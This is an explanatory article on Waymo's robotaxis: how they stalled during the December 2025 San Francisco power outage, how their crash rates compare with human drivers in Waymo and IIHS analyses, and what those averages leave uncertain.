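On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) includes messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

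| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for help rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor reports a Waymo car blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire |
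| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking and recalls |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo's cars were designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sent a request for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

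Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, although Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of them. In more than 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, gives the city's figure as more than 60 cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. These are probably the same cars, although Waymo's count of retrievals includes some that had parked out of the way.

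The number of dark signals doesn't fully explain the delays. Spread evenly over eleven hours, 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute. Five or six assistants could have kept up even if every crossing had required a 30-second answer. The requests must have been bunched together, taken much longer to answer, or failed to get through. Waymo describes a concentrated spike in requests. CBS News reports that the cars also lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed, but Waymo's filing doesn't give this as a cause.

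Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waiting for confirmation at a dark signal is cautious and does little harm when one car does it, but the policy failed because hundreds of cars were following it at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida reports Koopman's warning that a 98 percent success rate is not good enough for a fleet of 1,000 cars, because it would still leave 20 of them in trouble.

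Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there can cross dark signals without asking. This should work well in the next power cut, but it covers only one known kind of event. An earthquake, for example, could block streets and overload the phone network while the traffic lights stay on. Koopman wants a full rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

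On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again, this time during San Francisco's holiday celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for stricter standards for major events as well as emergencies.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. For the roughly 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. It reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent fewer involving cyclists and 82 percent fewer involving motorcyclists. These counts include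 crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

An earlier study by Waymo, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted after peer review, covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports similar reductions, including 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

Comparing robotaxi and human crash counts is difficult because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas drivers often don't report real crashes to the police. Waymo's researchers add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, instead removed minor incidents from the robotaxi total in its analysis of 2021 to 2024, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the description of each incident and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the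 police, which left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. A ratio below 1 means Waymo's rate was lower, and the last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
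| Hitting another car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall result is strong, but three crashes with cyclists are too few to support any conclusion. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, where the figure is based on two crashes.

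The result depends on the researchers' judgments about what people would report. They were confident about only 25 of the 64 crashes and marked the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88 percent lower than the human rate. Counting all 372 driverless incidents in their sample would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but most of these were too minor for a driver to report. IIHS and Waymo corrected for the problem in opposite ways and, reassuringly, both found about 80 percent fewer injury crashes, though both relied on Waymo's figures for its own mileage.

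### What remains uncertain

Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Zipper cites a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while American drivers average about 80 million miles per death. This makes Waymo's rate look higher, but a fleet with the human rate would have a 47 percent chance of at least two deaths over that distance. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that its mileage is still too low to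 draw conclusions about deaths alone.

The choice of human benchmark also matters. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and cars too old to have modern safety features. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, since the first concerns how people actually drive and the second concerns how well they could.

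Exposure, meaning where and how the cars drive, is harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars did more of their driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe, but the researchers had no mileage figures by speed limit to adjust for this.

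About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so some of the reduction in injuries doesn't come from better driving. Empty cars can't explain all of it, because the rate of all crashes, with or without injuries, was also 68 percent lower.

The safety record also reflects help from remote assistants and limits on where the cars drive. Passengers and other road users benefit from this whole arrangement, so it is reasonable to measure it all together. But we can't tell from the figures how safe the software would be without that help, or in places where Waymo has not yet driven.

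### What a good average can hide

Waymo achieved these results without a complete list of edge cases, so an incomplete list doesn't by itself make a car more dangerous than a human driver. Generalization, fallbacks, human help and a restricted domain can make up for much of what the list leaves out.

Unlisted situations could be dangerous without noticeably changing the safety record. Suppose a fleet's cars reach a closed freeway lane once per million miles, enter it every time, and injure someone one time in 50. That would add 0.02 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's total of about 0.66, a 3 percent increase that would be hard to detect in the overall figures. Road crews would still be at risk whenever one of these cars reached a lane where they were working.

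In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots". He imagines that self-driving cars reduce US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone who dies is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a car that was speeding and had run a red light. He argues that few people would accept this outcome, which he doesn't expect to happen, despite the large improvement in average safety.

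Crash statistics also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash. A robotaxi that delays a fire truck without touching it doesn't change the company's crash rate, even if a building burns for longer as a result. Regulators can act on such patterns before they show up in the averages, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.
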